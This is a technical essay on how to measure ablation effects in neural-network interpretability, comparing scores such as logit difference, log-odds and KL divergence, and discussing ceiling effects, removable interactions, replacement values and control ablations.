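Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) used both logits and probabilities in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, a study of how language models choose a letter in multiple-choice questions. They value logits partly because, as Zhang and Nanda also argue, logits show when a component pushes an answer below average. After the softmax, the demoted answer and an average one both have a probability near zero.

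They give three reasons for keeping probabilities as well. First, probabilities indicate how an answer ranks in the whole vocabulary, which matters because the model often outputs the top-ranked token. Second, probabilities put models with different logit scales on a common scale from 0 to 1. Third, probabilities separate a change specific to the answer from an equal rise or fall in all the logits, which cancels out in the softmax.

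One of their findings shows why the rest of the vocabulary matters. They labelled the options Q, Z, R and X instead of A, B, C and D, and converted the residual stream after each layer into scores for every token. Two of the models sometimes gave high scores to A, B, C and D first and switched to the letters in the prompt only in a late layer. The logit difference between Q and Z alone would not have revealed this, but the raw logits of enough tokens would have. The finding therefore supports looking beyond the chosen answers more than it supports using probability.

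*Beyond Patching* (2026) reports both the logit difference and the probability difference, which is the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. The probability difference lies between −1 and 1, and the paper describes it as more comparable across prompts. For the greater-than task, it is the total probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones, so a year to which the network assigns a very low probability hardly affects the result. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses logit difference for tasks whose right and wrong answers are single tokens, and probability difference for its other tasks.

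The probability difference has the same range on every prompt, but it has flat stretches where it barely changes with the logits. With two answers, it equals 2p − 1, so losing 2 logits lowers it by 0.08 in the first row of the table above and by 0.92 in the second. With a full vocabulary, it has another flat stretch in the middle. If the right answer has a probability of 0.010 and the wrong one 0.001, the right answer is ten times as likely, but the probability difference is only 0.009. The same ablation can therefore change the score by very different amounts on two prompts.

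KL divergence does not require the researcher to choose answers. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) found it the simplest and most robust score across its tasks, with one exception. But as Heimersheim and Nanda note, it also includes variation the researcher may not care about. Rounding can also make it infinite, as happened in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* when Pythia-160M gave some tokens probabilities so small that the computer rounded them to zero.

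### Log-odds

Log-odds take the whole vocabulary into account without flattening out. They are the logarithm of the right answer's probability divided by the probability of everything else:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) needed log-odds because their probabilities had saturated. Their program repeatedly cropped a photograph, each time keeping the crop for which an image classifier's probability of the correct class was highest. Some crops had probabilities too close to 100% to rank, but their log-odds still differed.

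Statisticians call this quantity the logit of p, which invites confusion with the logits that a network produces before the softmax. Funke and colleagues derive the connection. Let z be the network's logit for the right answer and R the sum of exp(zᵢ) over all the other answers. The softmax gives p = exp(z) / (exp(z) + R) and 1 − p = R / (exp(z) + R). Dividing the first by the second leaves exp(z) / R, so

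log-odds = z − ln R

An answer's log-odds equal its raw logit minus the log-sum-exp of the other logits. The raw logit alone doesn't determine the answer's probability, because adding 1 to every logit changes no probability. An answer with a logit of 6 can have a probability near 1 or near 0, depending on the other logits, whereas log-odds of 0 always correspond to a probability of one half.

The term ln R acts as a smooth version of the strongest rival's logit. In the invented three-word network, with logits of 6 for "Mary", 3 for "them" and 2 for "John", the log-odds of "Mary" are 2.69. Ablating head H, which adds 2 to the logit of "Mary", lowers the log-odds to 0.69, a fall equal to the head's full contribution. If an ablation instead raises "John" from 2 to 3, the logit difference between the names falls by 1 and the margin stays the same. The log-odds fall because "John" has become a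 more serious rival, but only by 0.38 because it was not the main one. In the example with nine wrong answers, where the change of answer was not visible in the average, the log-odds fall by 2.

Funke and colleagues also give a version for several right answers, the logarithm of the ratio of their combined probability to the combined probability of the rest. This would fix the problem with the greater-than sums if it were applied to the two-digit years alone, because a head that raises all years equally would leave the score unchanged.

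Log-odds share one weakness with log-probability. Zhang and Nanda's imagined head that raises the logits of all names would raise the log-odds of "Mary" if some words other than names are serious candidates. It would then look like part of the mechanism that chooses between names. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a probability rounds to exactly 1 once the log-odds exceed about 17, and the first formula then divides by zero. The second formula avoids this because it starts from the logits.

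Computing a score costs little compared with running the network, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend recording several. The table lists where each can mislead.

| Score | Ceiling | Floor | What it ignores | Typical false result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | yes | yes | size of the margin | a component that supplies much of the margin looks irrelevant |
| Probability | yes, near 1 | yes, near 0 | which rival gained or lost | a harmful head goes unnoticed after strong corruption |
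| Probability difference | yes, near 1 | yes, near −1; also flat near 0 if both answers are unlikely | how the remaining probability is spread | a clear preference between two unlikely answers looks like none |
| Log-probability | yes, near p = 1 | no | which rival gained or lost | a component looks unimportant because the network was already sure |
| KL divergence from the intact output | small changes if the intact network is nearly certain of the right answer | small changes if it had almost ruled that answer out | which answer is right | a shift among irrelevant words looks like an effect on the task |
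| Raw logit | no | no | all other answers | a component that raises every logit looks important |
| Logit difference | no | no | all answers except the two compared | general damage looks like partial recovery |
| Log-odds | no | no | which rival gained or lost | a head that raises all names seems to choose between them |

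## What can be concluded when the measuring scale may be non-linear

Suppose that removing an attention head lowers a network's accuracy from 99% to 97% on an easy task and from 70% to 55% on a hard one. The hard task loses 15 percentage points and the easy one only 2, so the head seems to matter more for the hard task. But in log-odds the easy task loses 1.12 and the hard one 0.65, which makes the head seem more important for the easy task. Both calculations are correct, but log-odds give more weight to changes near the ceiling. We can't tell from the four percentages alone how much weight those changes should get.

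When the effect of ablating a head differs between two tasks, statisticians call this an interaction between the head and the task. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome scale makes the effects additive. In the example, ablating the head would then change the transformed score by the same amount on both tasks. Psychologists have worried about removable interactions for decades, because their scores are usually indirect measures of what interests them.

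### Loftus's argument

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained the problem for memory experiments. The argument has five steps:

1. The claim is about an underlying quantity. A memory researcher cares about the quality of the information that a person has stored, and counts right answers only because they reflect it.
2. The researcher usually knows that the score rises with this quantity, but not how steeply it rises at each point.
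3. A rising curve preserves order. The condition with the higher score also has more of the underlying quantity.
4. A rising curve need not preserve distances. Ten points may correspond to a large underlying change in one part of the scale and a small one in another.
5. To say that one effect is larger than another is to compare two distances. The scores therefore support the claim only if it holds for every curve that the researcher can't rule out.

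Loftus imagines an experiment in which people recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. The recall score falls with time in both conditions, but it falls further in the second. We can conclude that people remember more in the first condition and that memory declines with time, but not that people forget faster in the second.

To show why, Loftus draws four curves that could connect the quality of the memory to the score. One is a straight line, so the difference in scores reflects a matching difference in memory. The other three rise steeply and then flatten out, but their shapes differ slightly. On the first of these, people still forget faster in the second condition. On the next, they forget equally fast in both, and on the last they forget more slowly in the second condition.

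The same thing happens to the head in the invented example. The table shows its four accuracies converted to five scales, all of which preserve their order.

| Scale | Loss on the easy task | Loss on the hard task | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 2 | 15 | hard |
| Complementary log-log, ln(−ln(1 − p)) | 0.27 | 0.41 | hard |
| Rank among the four scores | 1 | 1 | equal |
| Probit | 0.45 | 0.40 | easy, slightly |
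| Log-odds | 1.12 | 0.65 | easy |

The probit of 97% is how many standard deviations above the mean a value must be to exceed 97% of a normal population. *Interpretation of interaction* suggests log-odds for right-or-wrong data, and sometimes probits, so both are ordinary choices. Probits would be the right scale if the margins on each test were normally distributed, as in the invented example used earlier to explain accuracy. With a standard deviation of 1.5 logits on both tests, the head would add nearly the same amount on each, 0.67 logits on the easy one and 0.60 on the hard one.

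### Why the ceiling pattern is ambiguous

When the curve relating underlying performance to score flattens towards the top, the same underlying loss lowers high scores less than low ones. So if ablation lowers the score less on the easy task than on the hard one, the curve's shape may fully explain the difference. On a graph, the lines for the intact and ablated networks converge towards high scores, as is usual near a ceiling.

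The opposite pattern is easier to interpret. Suppose the easy task fell from 99% to 80% and the hard one from 70% to 55%. The easy task would have lost more points even though the curve is flatter in that range, so its underlying loss would be larger on every curve of this kind. The same would be true if both tasks had lost 15 points.

Loftus works through five kinds of curve. The table lists the differences between effects that each could produce when the underlying effects are equal.

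| What the researcher knows about the curve | Differences it could produce by itself |
|---|---|
| It rises | any difference that doesn't cross over |
| It is S-shaped | the same |
| It flattens towards high scores | smaller effects at high scores |
| It steepens towards high scores | larger effects at high scores |
| It is a straight line | none |

A researcher who knows only that the curve is S-shaped can conclude no more than one who knows only that it rises. An S-shaped curve steepens in its lower part and flattens in its upper part, so it can shrink effects at either end. Probability and accuracy typically follow such curves. The rule for flattening curves applies only if all the scores lie above the steepest point, which is 50% for the probability of one of two answers. If they all lie below that point, the rule for steepening curves applies, and the ambiguous result is a smaller effect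 at the lower score.

Loftus assumes that no score is exactly 0% or 100%. At those limits the curve may be completely flat, so two conditions with the same score can still differ in the underlying quantity. But the argument also applies to scores far from the limits. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, regard ceiling and floor effects as symptoms of a deeper problem with non-linear scales. In their example of a 100 km drive, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. Equal increases in speed save different amounts of time, even though neither measure is near a limit.

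### Comparisons that survive

In the invented example, the four scores in order are 55, 70, 97 and 99. An order-preserving rescaling can give each of the three gaps between them any positive size. The hard task's loss is the first gap and the easy task's loss is the last, so the choice of rescaling can determine which loss is larger.

Suppose ablation lowered the score on the easy task from 90% to 50% and on the hard task from 70% to 60%. The easy task's loss would then be larger on any scale that keeps scores in the same order, because the range from 50% to 90% contains the range from 60% to 70%. This is called a crossover interaction because the lines on a graph cross, with the intact network doing better on the easy task and the ablated network doing better on the hard one.

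A crossover is most convincing when an ablation lowers one score and raises another. Suppose a head lowers the logit of every word that has already appeared in the prompt. Removing the head might lower accuracy from 80% to 60% on prompts where the correct next word is new, and raise it from 50% to 65% on prompts where the correct next word is a repeat. No order-preserving rescaling can turn a fall into a rise, so the head must affect the two tasks differently.

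Comparisons between components on a single task are also safer than comparisons between tasks. If a network scores 99% intact, 97% without head A and 90% without head B, then removing B has the larger effect on any scale that increases with the score, because the drop from 99% to 90% includes the drop from 99% to 97%. But the scores don't show that B matters four and a half times as much as A, because that ratio depends on the scale.

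Ablation studies usually pay too little attention to the assumption that one curve connects the underlying quantity to the score in all conditions, but two tests can have different curves. Suppose a component adds 1 logit to every margin on two tests, and the intact network gets 84% on both. If the margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 logit on one test and 4 on the other, removing the component lowers accuracy to 50% on the first test and 77% on the second. The first fall covers the whole range of the second, so a shared curve would imply a larger contribution to the first test, but the component contributes the same amount to both. When each test may have its own curve, the scores can only establish the direction of each effect. We can still draw conclusions from one score falling while the other rises, but not from the sizes of two falls.

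The second assumption is that the score always rises with the underlying quantity, but averaging over many prompts can make this false. When Xu separately removed two groups of heads from OLMoE on the greater-than task, the group whose removal reduced accuracy more reduced logit difference slightly less. Because both losses were measured from the same intact network, no increasing function could convert average logit difference into average accuracy. The differences were small and may be partly noise, but even a ranking on a single task can depend on which average a researcher chooses.

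### Lines that only touch

An ablation near a ceiling often seems to have no effect on the easy task. For example, accuracy might stay at 99% there while it falls from 70% to 55% on the hard task. Loftus counts this interaction as interpretable, because any strictly increasing rescaling of accuracy keeps a zero effect distinct from a loss. Wagenmakers and colleagues call it "borderline nonremovable", because it depends on the easy-task effect being exactly zero. A non-significant result doesn't show that the effect is zero, especially near a ceiling, where small differences are hard to detect. If the easy task lost a tenth of a point, a rescaling could remove the interaction.

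Such results are common, at least in psychology. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined all 88 articles that the journal *Psychology and Aging* published in 2008 and found 66 significant interactions between two factors with two levels each. They classified only four as true crossovers, 42 as borderline and 20 as removable. For nearly half of the interactions, the articles gave too little statistical detail, so Wagenmakers and colleagues had to judge from the graphs.

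They also gave 100 people, mostly psychology students and academics, graphs of invented experiments and asked whether they agreed with a conclusion about the underlying psychological process. When the interaction was removable, about half agreed with the conclusion, and only four people identified the problem. None of the 14 introductory statistics textbooks they checked mentioned it. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, warn psychologists about the same issue. They explain that interactions can appear or disappear with the choice of scale, including when a bounded scale has floor and ceiling effects.

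Nobody seems to have surveyed ablation studies in a similar way. These studies often compare a component's effects across tasks or models, so they run the same risk whenever the scores before ablation differ.

### The smallest of three effects

Loftus was concerned with interactions, but Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) show in *Buy three but get only two* that the problem is broader. An experiment with two factors at two levels each, such as two tasks each run with and without a head, has three effects: the average difference between the tasks, the average effect of the ablation, and the interaction. Garcia-Marques et al. argue that the smallest of the three is always uninterpretable if the researcher knows only that the score rises with the underlying quantity.

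The reason takes a little algebra. Call the four scores w₁ < w₂ < w₃ < w₄. Each effect compares the sum of two scores with the sum of the other two, and there are only three ways to split them:

- (w₄ + w₃) − (w₂ + w₁), which is always positive
- (w₄ + w₂) − (w₃ + w₁) = (w₄ − w₃) + (w₂ − w₁), which is also always positive
- (w₄ + w₁) − (w₃ + w₂) = (w₄ − w₃) − (w₂ − w₁), which can be positive, negative or zero

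The last comparison is always the smallest in absolute size because it is the difference between two separate gaps, while the line above it is their sum. Its sign depends on which gap is wider, and an order-preserving rescaling can make either one wider.

In the example of the easy and hard tasks, the average difference between the tasks is 35.5 points and the average effect of the ablation is 8.5 points. Measured on the same basis, the interaction is 6.5 points, which is half the difference between the ablation's effects on the two tasks (15 and 2). The interaction is the smallest of the three effects, so it is the one that a change of scale can remove.

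In the example of the head that lowers the logits of earlier words, the interaction is 17.5 points, the difference between the tasks is 12.5, and the average effect of the ablation is 2.5. The interaction would remain on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order, but the average harm from ablation might not. If the scores are replaced by ranks from 1 to 4, the score on one task falls by two ranks and the score on the other rises by two, so the average effect is zero. Averaging an ablation effect over tasks that move in opposite directions may thus lead to a conclusion that depends on the scale.

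The same reasoning applies when the two factors are two components, each either present or ablated. Claims that one component can substitute for another depend on this kind of interaction.

### Additive conjoint measurement

A design with more than two levels of each factor can reveal interactions that no rescaling removes, even when no lines cross. The theory of additive conjoint measurement provides a test for them that uses only the order of the scores. If some order-preserving rescaling makes every score the sum of one number for its row and one for its column, the data are compatible with no interaction.

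The table uses numbers from Loftus, relabelled here as an ablation study with three tests and two heads. The numbers in brackets are one possible rescaling.

| Test | Intact | Head A removed | Head B removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% (9) | 70% (8) | 50% (6) |
| Medium | 65% (7) | 50% (6) | 45% (4) |
| Hard | 40% (3) | 35% (2) | 10% (0) |

Measured in percentage points, the heads seem to matter to very different degrees on the three tests. Removing head A lowers the score by 20 points on the easy test, 15 on the medium one and 5 on the hard one, while removing head B lowers it by 40, 20 and 30. The numbers in brackets have the same order as the percentages, but on that scale removing A always lowers the score by 1 and removing B always lowers it by 3.

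Conjoint measurement gives what are called cancellation conditions for such a scale to exist. Single cancellation requires the tests to have the same order in every column and the ablations to have the same order in every row. With only two rows or two columns, a violation of this condition is the crossover described above. With three of each, the scores must also satisfy double cancellation.

To see how double cancellation works, suppose each head contributes a fixed amount to every test, on some unknown scale. The network does better on the easy test without A (70%) than on the medium test intact (65%), so the easy test's advantage over the medium test must be larger than A's contribution. It also does better on the medium test without B (45%) than on the hard test without A (35%), so the medium test's advantage over the hard test must be larger than B's contribution minus A's. Adding the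 two inequalities cancels A's contribution, which leaves the easy test's advantage over the hard test larger than B's contribution. The network must therefore do better on the easy test without B than on the hard test intact.

The condition holds in the table, with 50% against 40%. It would fail if the intact score on the hard test were 55%. Every row and column would still have the same order, but no rescaling could make the contributions constant. The interaction would then be real, provided that one curve applies to all three tests.

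Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* points out that any data that fit an additive scale also fit a non-additive scale produced by an order-preserving transformation of the first. The order of the scores can therefore show only that constant contributions are possible, not that the scale in brackets is the true one.

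Sampling error is another problem, because the conditions concern exact order and measured scores vary by chance. With 100 items per test, a violation of 5 points could easily arise by chance. *ConjointChecks* (Domingue, 2024) provides software for testing single and double cancellation in right-or-wrong data that contain measurement error.

Dunn and Anderson (2024), in *The monotonic linear model*, propose a more direct test. They think researchers have made little use of Loftus's ideas because there was no statistical procedure for deciding whether, and to what extent, an interaction is removable. They test the hypothesis that the factors have additive effects on an underlying quantity and that the score is some unknown increasing function of it. Such a test is attractive for ablation studies because the researcher doesn't have to choose between points, probits and log-odds beforehand.

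### Are logits the right scale?

A researcher who studies neural networks could object that none of this is necessary. Psychologists don't know the curve between memory and recall, but the softmax is an exact formula that can be used to calculate logits from probabilities. Loftus himself calls his arguments superfluous when researchers know the exact curve, because they can convert each score into the underlying quantity and analyse that. His example is d′, a measure of how well people distinguish old items from new ones, which psychologists calculate from the rates of correct and false recognition.

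The objection is right about the last step of the computation, where the softmax converts logits to probabilities by a known function. If an ablation lowers the probability of the right answer from 99% to 97% on one prompt and from 70% to 55% on another, its log-odds have fallen by 1.12 and 0.65. Accuracy is a share of items and doesn't come out of a softmax, so a researcher who wants to know what happened to the margins behind it has to record them.

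Even when the softmax is known, it is an empirical question whether equal changes in logits are equal contributions, because the answer depends on how the network combines its components. The main argument that they are equal is that components add their outputs to the residual stream, which is also the reason Heimersheim and Nanda give for preferring the logit difference. A component can therefore easily add 1 to the logit difference. Multiplying the difference by 1.5 or raising a probability by 0.20 is harder, because the component would have to adjust its output to what the other components had already contributed.

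Layer normalisation aside, this argument is good for a component's direct contribution. It is weaker for the total effect of an ablation, which includes changes in later components. Heimersheim and Nanda say that additivity isn't a requirement and that it fails if a component's output depends on the logit difference it receives. They recommend logits because they seem to work well in practice. The experience of these researchers is useful evidence, but it isn't a systematic test.

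The logit difference can mislead when a component multiplies it. A hypothetical component that multiplies it by 1.5 raises it from 2 to 3 on a hard prompt and from 6 to 9 on an easy one. Removing the component lowers the difference by 1 logit on the hard prompt and 3 on the easy one, so the component looks three times as important on the easy prompt. But it performs the same operation on both, and its effects are equal on a logarithmic scale of the logit difference. The apparent interaction between the component and prompt difficulty therefore comes from the choice of scale.

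Additivity can also fail when a component works through others. Garcia-Marques and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary study of runners preparing for a 5 km race. Having a friend to run with adds one training run per week, whether people learn about the race a week or three months beforehand. But training has diminishing returns. A third weekly run lowers the race time from 30 to 25 minutes, while a fifth lowers it only from 23 to 22. A better measure of the outcome won't help, because the stopwatch is already accurate and the non-linearity lies between the training and the race time.

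A transformer has many such steps. An attention head uses a softmax to divide its attention between positions, so its attention can saturate just as an output probability can. Suppose that a name mover head adds up to 4 logits to "Mary", in proportion to the share of its attention that "Mary" gets, and that only one other position competes for attention. An earlier head adds 2 to the attention score of "Mary" before the softmax. If the score of "Mary" is then 5 higher than the other position's, removing the earlier head lowers the share of "Mary" from 99% to 95%, and the logit difference falls by only 0.16. If the score is only 1 higher, the share falls from 73% to 27%, and the logit difference falls by 1.85, although the earlier head adds 2 in both cases. A ceiling inside the network can therefore hide the earlier head's contribution even though the logit difference has no ceiling of its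 own.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using quantities inside the model as scores in some cases, such as a name mover's attention to the right name. In the invented example, that score would have the same ceiling because it is the softmax's output, but the attention scores before the softmax would show the full contribution of 2.

Wagenmakers and colleagues doubt that there is a single proper scale, even when researchers have a good model. A standard model of quick decisions converts response times into drift rates, which represent how fast a person accumulates evidence. An interaction in response times may disappear in drift rates, but it could reappear in the firing of neurons if drift rates depend non-linearly on that firing. Wagenmakers and colleagues conclude that a removable interaction is meaningful only in terms of the quantity the researcher has chosen to describe.

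This seems right for networks too, though researchers have an advantage here because they can record every intermediate quantity. They can validly report that removing a head lowers the logit difference by 1 on hard prompts and 3 on easy ones. For someone who cares about accuracy, it is just as valid to report that accuracy falls by 15 points on the hard task and 2 on the easy one. The problem arises when a researcher drops the unit and says that the head matters more for one task than the other.

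If the claim has to be that general, it is sensible to check it on several scales. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025), a paper on wellbeing surveys, recommends that analysts routinely report whether their results hold under order-preserving transformations of the outcome. Wagenmakers and colleagues also suggest trying several plausible scales, though Garcia-Marques and colleagues caution that agreement between them doesn't prove the result, because the true curve may be one that nobody tried. The head in the first example fails this check, since points and log-odds give opposite answers. Recording the margins on both tasks would show how the head affects the network's output, and measuring the components it feeds into would help show whether a ceiling upstream of the output is hiding part of its contribution.

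## Choosing the reference point: replacement values, chance level and control ablations

Even on an agreed scale, the size of an ablation effect depends on what replaces the component's output. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for that output, so every ablation has to insert some value that the rest of the network then uses. Depending on how much that value disrupts the network, the score can fall to its floor or stay near its ceiling.

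### Four replacement values

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) compare the common methods and propose a new one. The table applies these methods to an invented head that outputs a single number, 5 on half the prompts and 3 on the other half.

| Method | Steps | Value inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | write zero at each token position | 0 |
| Mean ablation | run the network on many prompts, average the head's output at each position, and insert the average | 4 |
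| Resample ablation | pick another prompt at random, run the network on it, and copy the head's output from there | 5 or 3 |
| Optimal ablation | start from the average, then adjust it by gradient descent until the ablated network's predictions are as close as possible to the intact network's | depends on the rest of the network |

In all four methods, the inserted value does not depend on the current prompt. Li and Janson call this total ablation. They averaged activations over 20,000 prompts of different lengths. At a position that only the longest prompt reaches, the average would be that prompt's own activation and would therefore depend on the prompt, so they pooled the late positions. They also left the first position alone because it holds the same padding token in every prompt.

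Zero ablation changes the invented head's output by 5 or 3, but mean ablation changes it by only 1. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting a head's output into its average and the deviation from that average on the current prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts and mean ablation removes only the deviation. If later layers always received about 4 from this head during training, they may depend on it as a constant, and they were never trained to handle a zero.

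*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a few activations that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest and vary little between inputs. There are typically fewer than ten, according to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026). Setting them to zero in one model made its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better) infinite on all three text collections, but setting them to their averages made almost no difference. Perplexity can't get worse than infinite, so if ablating other components also made it infinite, those components couldn't be ranked by importance.

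Mean ablation can have the opposite problem. In preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, the practical versions of it often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The paper therefore uses zero ablation, but treats a large drop only as evidence that the network needs the heads' complete output.

### Lost information and false information

An ablation can lower the score in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. In deletion, the network loses the information the component supplied. In spoofing, the inserted value gives the network false information, either because it suggests a different input or because it conflicts with the other activations in a way that never occurred in training.

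Suppose a network has to tell two equally common inputs apart, relies entirely on one component to do so, and gives the right label a probability of 99%. If an ablation removes the component's information, the network can do no better than give each label 50%, which is a KL divergence of 0.64 nats from its intact output. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's output from the other input, the network gives the wrong label 99%, and the divergence is 4.5 nats. The second ablation removes no more information than the first, so the additional 3.9 nats come from the misleading information it inserts.

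Optimal ablation is meant to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. Let P(x) be the intact network's predictions on prompt x, and Pₐ(x) its predictions when the component's output is fixed at a. The optimal constant is

a* = arg minₐ E[KL(P(x) ‖ Pₐ(x))]

where E is the average over the prompts of the task. The component's importance is the average divergence that remains at a*. Li and Janson argue that this answers the right question, namely how well the network could have done without the component. They prove that no total ablation has a smaller effect. A random replacement gives an average over many constants, and none of those constants does better than a*. If another method shows a larger effect, they attribute the excess to spoofing, since a* gives away no more about the prompt.

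The test covered the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. The table also includes counterfactual ablation, a form of noising that replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names.

| Replacement | Average effect (KL divergence) | Optimal effect as a share of this effect, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
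|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

On this definition, spoofing would account for about nine tenths of the zero-ablation effect and two thirds of the mean-ablation effect for the typical component. Counterfactual ablation leaves some information in place, because the two sentences share most of their words, yet its average effect is more than eight times that of optimal ablation. Li and Janson take this as further evidence that spoofing causes most of the measured damage. They also cite the high rank correlation with counterfactual ablation as support for their method. This support is indirect, since by their own account counterfactual ablation also involves some spoofing.

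Optimal ablation has its own weaknesses. Li and Janson acknowledge that there may be no neutral constant for a component that always carries specific information, and that the optimised constant may activate mechanisms the network doesn't normally use for the task. The constant is also fitted to the task's prompts. If "Mary" were the right answer on every prompt, a constant could supply "Mary", and the component that normally does so would look useless. Mean ablation has the same problem. Optimal ablation also produces the smallest effects, so a graded score matters even more than with zero ablation, because accuracy near the ceiling would hardly change.

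Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to take replacement values from a corrupted prompt, partly because these tend to disturb the network less than zeros or averages. But these values preserve the information that the two prompts share. In their example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the components that distinguish the two politicians. It misses those that detect a political leader or indicate that the answer is a country, because they behave the same way in both runs.

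The choice of replacement value matters more in some studies than in others. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the same group of components in GPT-2 small was most important for a factual recall task under zero and mean ablation, although the effect sizes differed. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ablated sets of components in five language models on six tasks, and the accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. The choice mattered more in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which ranked heads by their ablation effects to find known backup heads. A backup head ranked above another head 60% of the time with zero ablation and 75% with mean ablation, compared with 50% for random ranking. In *Through the Looking Glass*, changing the replacement value changed the measured effect of removing a set of components by seven points, and changed the score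 by thirty points when everything except that set was replaced.

### Points, shares and chance level

The next choice is how to summarise the drop. Let S₀ be the intact score, S₁ the score after ablation and c the score that guessing would achieve. Three summaries are common:

- points lost: S₀ − S₁
- share of the intact score lost: (S₀ − S₁) / S₀
- share of the distance above chance lost: (S₀ − S₁) / (S₀ − c)

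Suppose an ablation lowers accuracy from 90% to 80% on task A, which offers two choices, and from 60% to 50% on task B, which is open-ended.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy after ablation | 80% | 50% |
| Chance level | 50% | about 0% |
| Points lost | 10 | 10 |
| Share of intact score lost | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| Share of distance above chance lost | 25% | 16.7% |

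The tasks lose equally many points, B loses more of its intact score, and A loses more of its distance above chance. (A also loses more in log-odds, 0.81 against 0.41.)

Correcting for chance assumes that the network can solve a share k of the items and answers the rest at random. Its accuracy S is then k + (1 − k)c, so k = (S − c) / (1 − c). On task A, the share it can solve falls from 80% to 60%, a loss of a quarter. Accuracy falls by only half as many percentage points, because random answers are right on half of the items the network can no longer solve. On task B, where random answers add nothing to accuracy, the share falls from 60% to 50%.

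Real networks don't divide items neatly into known and guessed, and chance level isn't always a floor. Li and Subramani count an answer as right only if it is the network's top prediction from the whole vocabulary. On their Boolean logic task, where the answer is "true" or "false", guessing randomly between the two would get about half of the items right. But a badly damaged network may output some other word and score zero, so the drop in accuracy can be more than 100% of the intact network's margin above chance. A researcher who wants to use the correction should compare only the logits of the permitted answers.

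The correction also becomes unstable when the intact score is near chance. Gemma 2 2B Instruct got 57% on the Boolean task, only about 7 points above guessing. Li and Subramani use 200 test items for ablations, so sampling error alone has a standard deviation of 3.5 points at that accuracy, half of the gap that the correction divides by. They had a related problem when they ablated OLMo-2-1B at successive stages of its training. Its intact accuracy was around chance for most of that period, so they found the effects hard to interpret.

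None of these summaries removes a ceiling effect. On a single task, each one divides the points lost by a fixed number, so the ranking of components doesn't change and any damage not reflected in accuracy stays hidden. In the earlier example of a component worth 1 logit, the losses of 1.9 points on the easy test and 21 on the moderate one become 1.9% and 25% of the intact score, which slightly widens the gap.

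Reporting an ablation's effect as a share of the intact score also requires a score that is zero when the model can't do the task at all. Log-probability is zero at its ceiling, when the probability is 100%, so it can't be used this way. A fall from −0.01 to −0.05 nats is a loss of 400% of the intact score, although the probability falls only from 99% to 95%.

### Keeping only the items the network gets right

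Researchers often discard the items that the intact network gets wrong, because there is little point in looking for the mechanism behind an answer the network doesn't give. But this filter sets the intact network's accuracy to 100%, so any disturbance can only lower it.

Suppose a network gets 800 of 1,000 items right. Ablating an irrelevant component shifts the network's outputs slightly at random, so that 40 right answers become wrong and 40 wrong answers become right. Accuracy on the full test stays at 80%, which correctly suggests that the component doesn't help. If the test is filtered to the 800 items the network originally got right, accuracy falls from 100% to 95% and the component seems to contribute five points, because the filter has removed every item that could have improved.

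On a two-choice test, the filter also keeps items that the network answered correctly by chance. Under the guessing model, a network with 80% accuracy answers 60% of the items correctly without guessing and another 20% by guessing. A quarter of the items kept are therefore correct guesses, and even a small disturbance might reverse them.

A control ablation on the same filtered items shows how large a drop to expect from any disturbance. If removing an irrelevant component also lowers accuracy by five points, a five-point drop is little evidence that a component matters. Researchers can also report results on all items alongside the filtered results, or select the items that the network answers correctly in a different wording. Selecting by a different wording doesn't force the intact network's accuracy on the tested wording to be 100%. A study that compares several networks should use the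 same items for all of them, because filtering separately for each network gives each one a different test.

Filtering prompts for accuracy can leave some scores below their ceiling. In an experiment on factual recall, Li and Janson kept only prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, but the average probability of the right answer was just 30.6%, so it could still rise or fall. But they set the loss to zero on any prompt where that probability rose above the intact model's level. This reintroduces the asymmetry, because random rises no longer cancel random falls.

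### Control ablations

Removing almost anything from a network does some damage, so an ablation effect needs a comparison. Li and Subramani ablate a circuit, then ablate a random set of other components, and define the circuit's necessity as

(accuracy with random set ablated − accuracy with circuit ablated) / intact accuracy

The random set contains as many heads and as many MLP layers as the circuit. MLP layers make up about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of a circuit. A random set matched only on size would therefore consist almost entirely of heads, and any difference between it and the circuit could reflect the larger role of MLP layers.

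It isn't always possible to find a control of the same type and size as the circuit. In the two Gemma 2 models, one of Li and Subramani's methods for finding circuits selects almost only MLP layers. Each model has only 26 MLP layers, so a circuit of about 20 components would leave too few outside it for a matched control.

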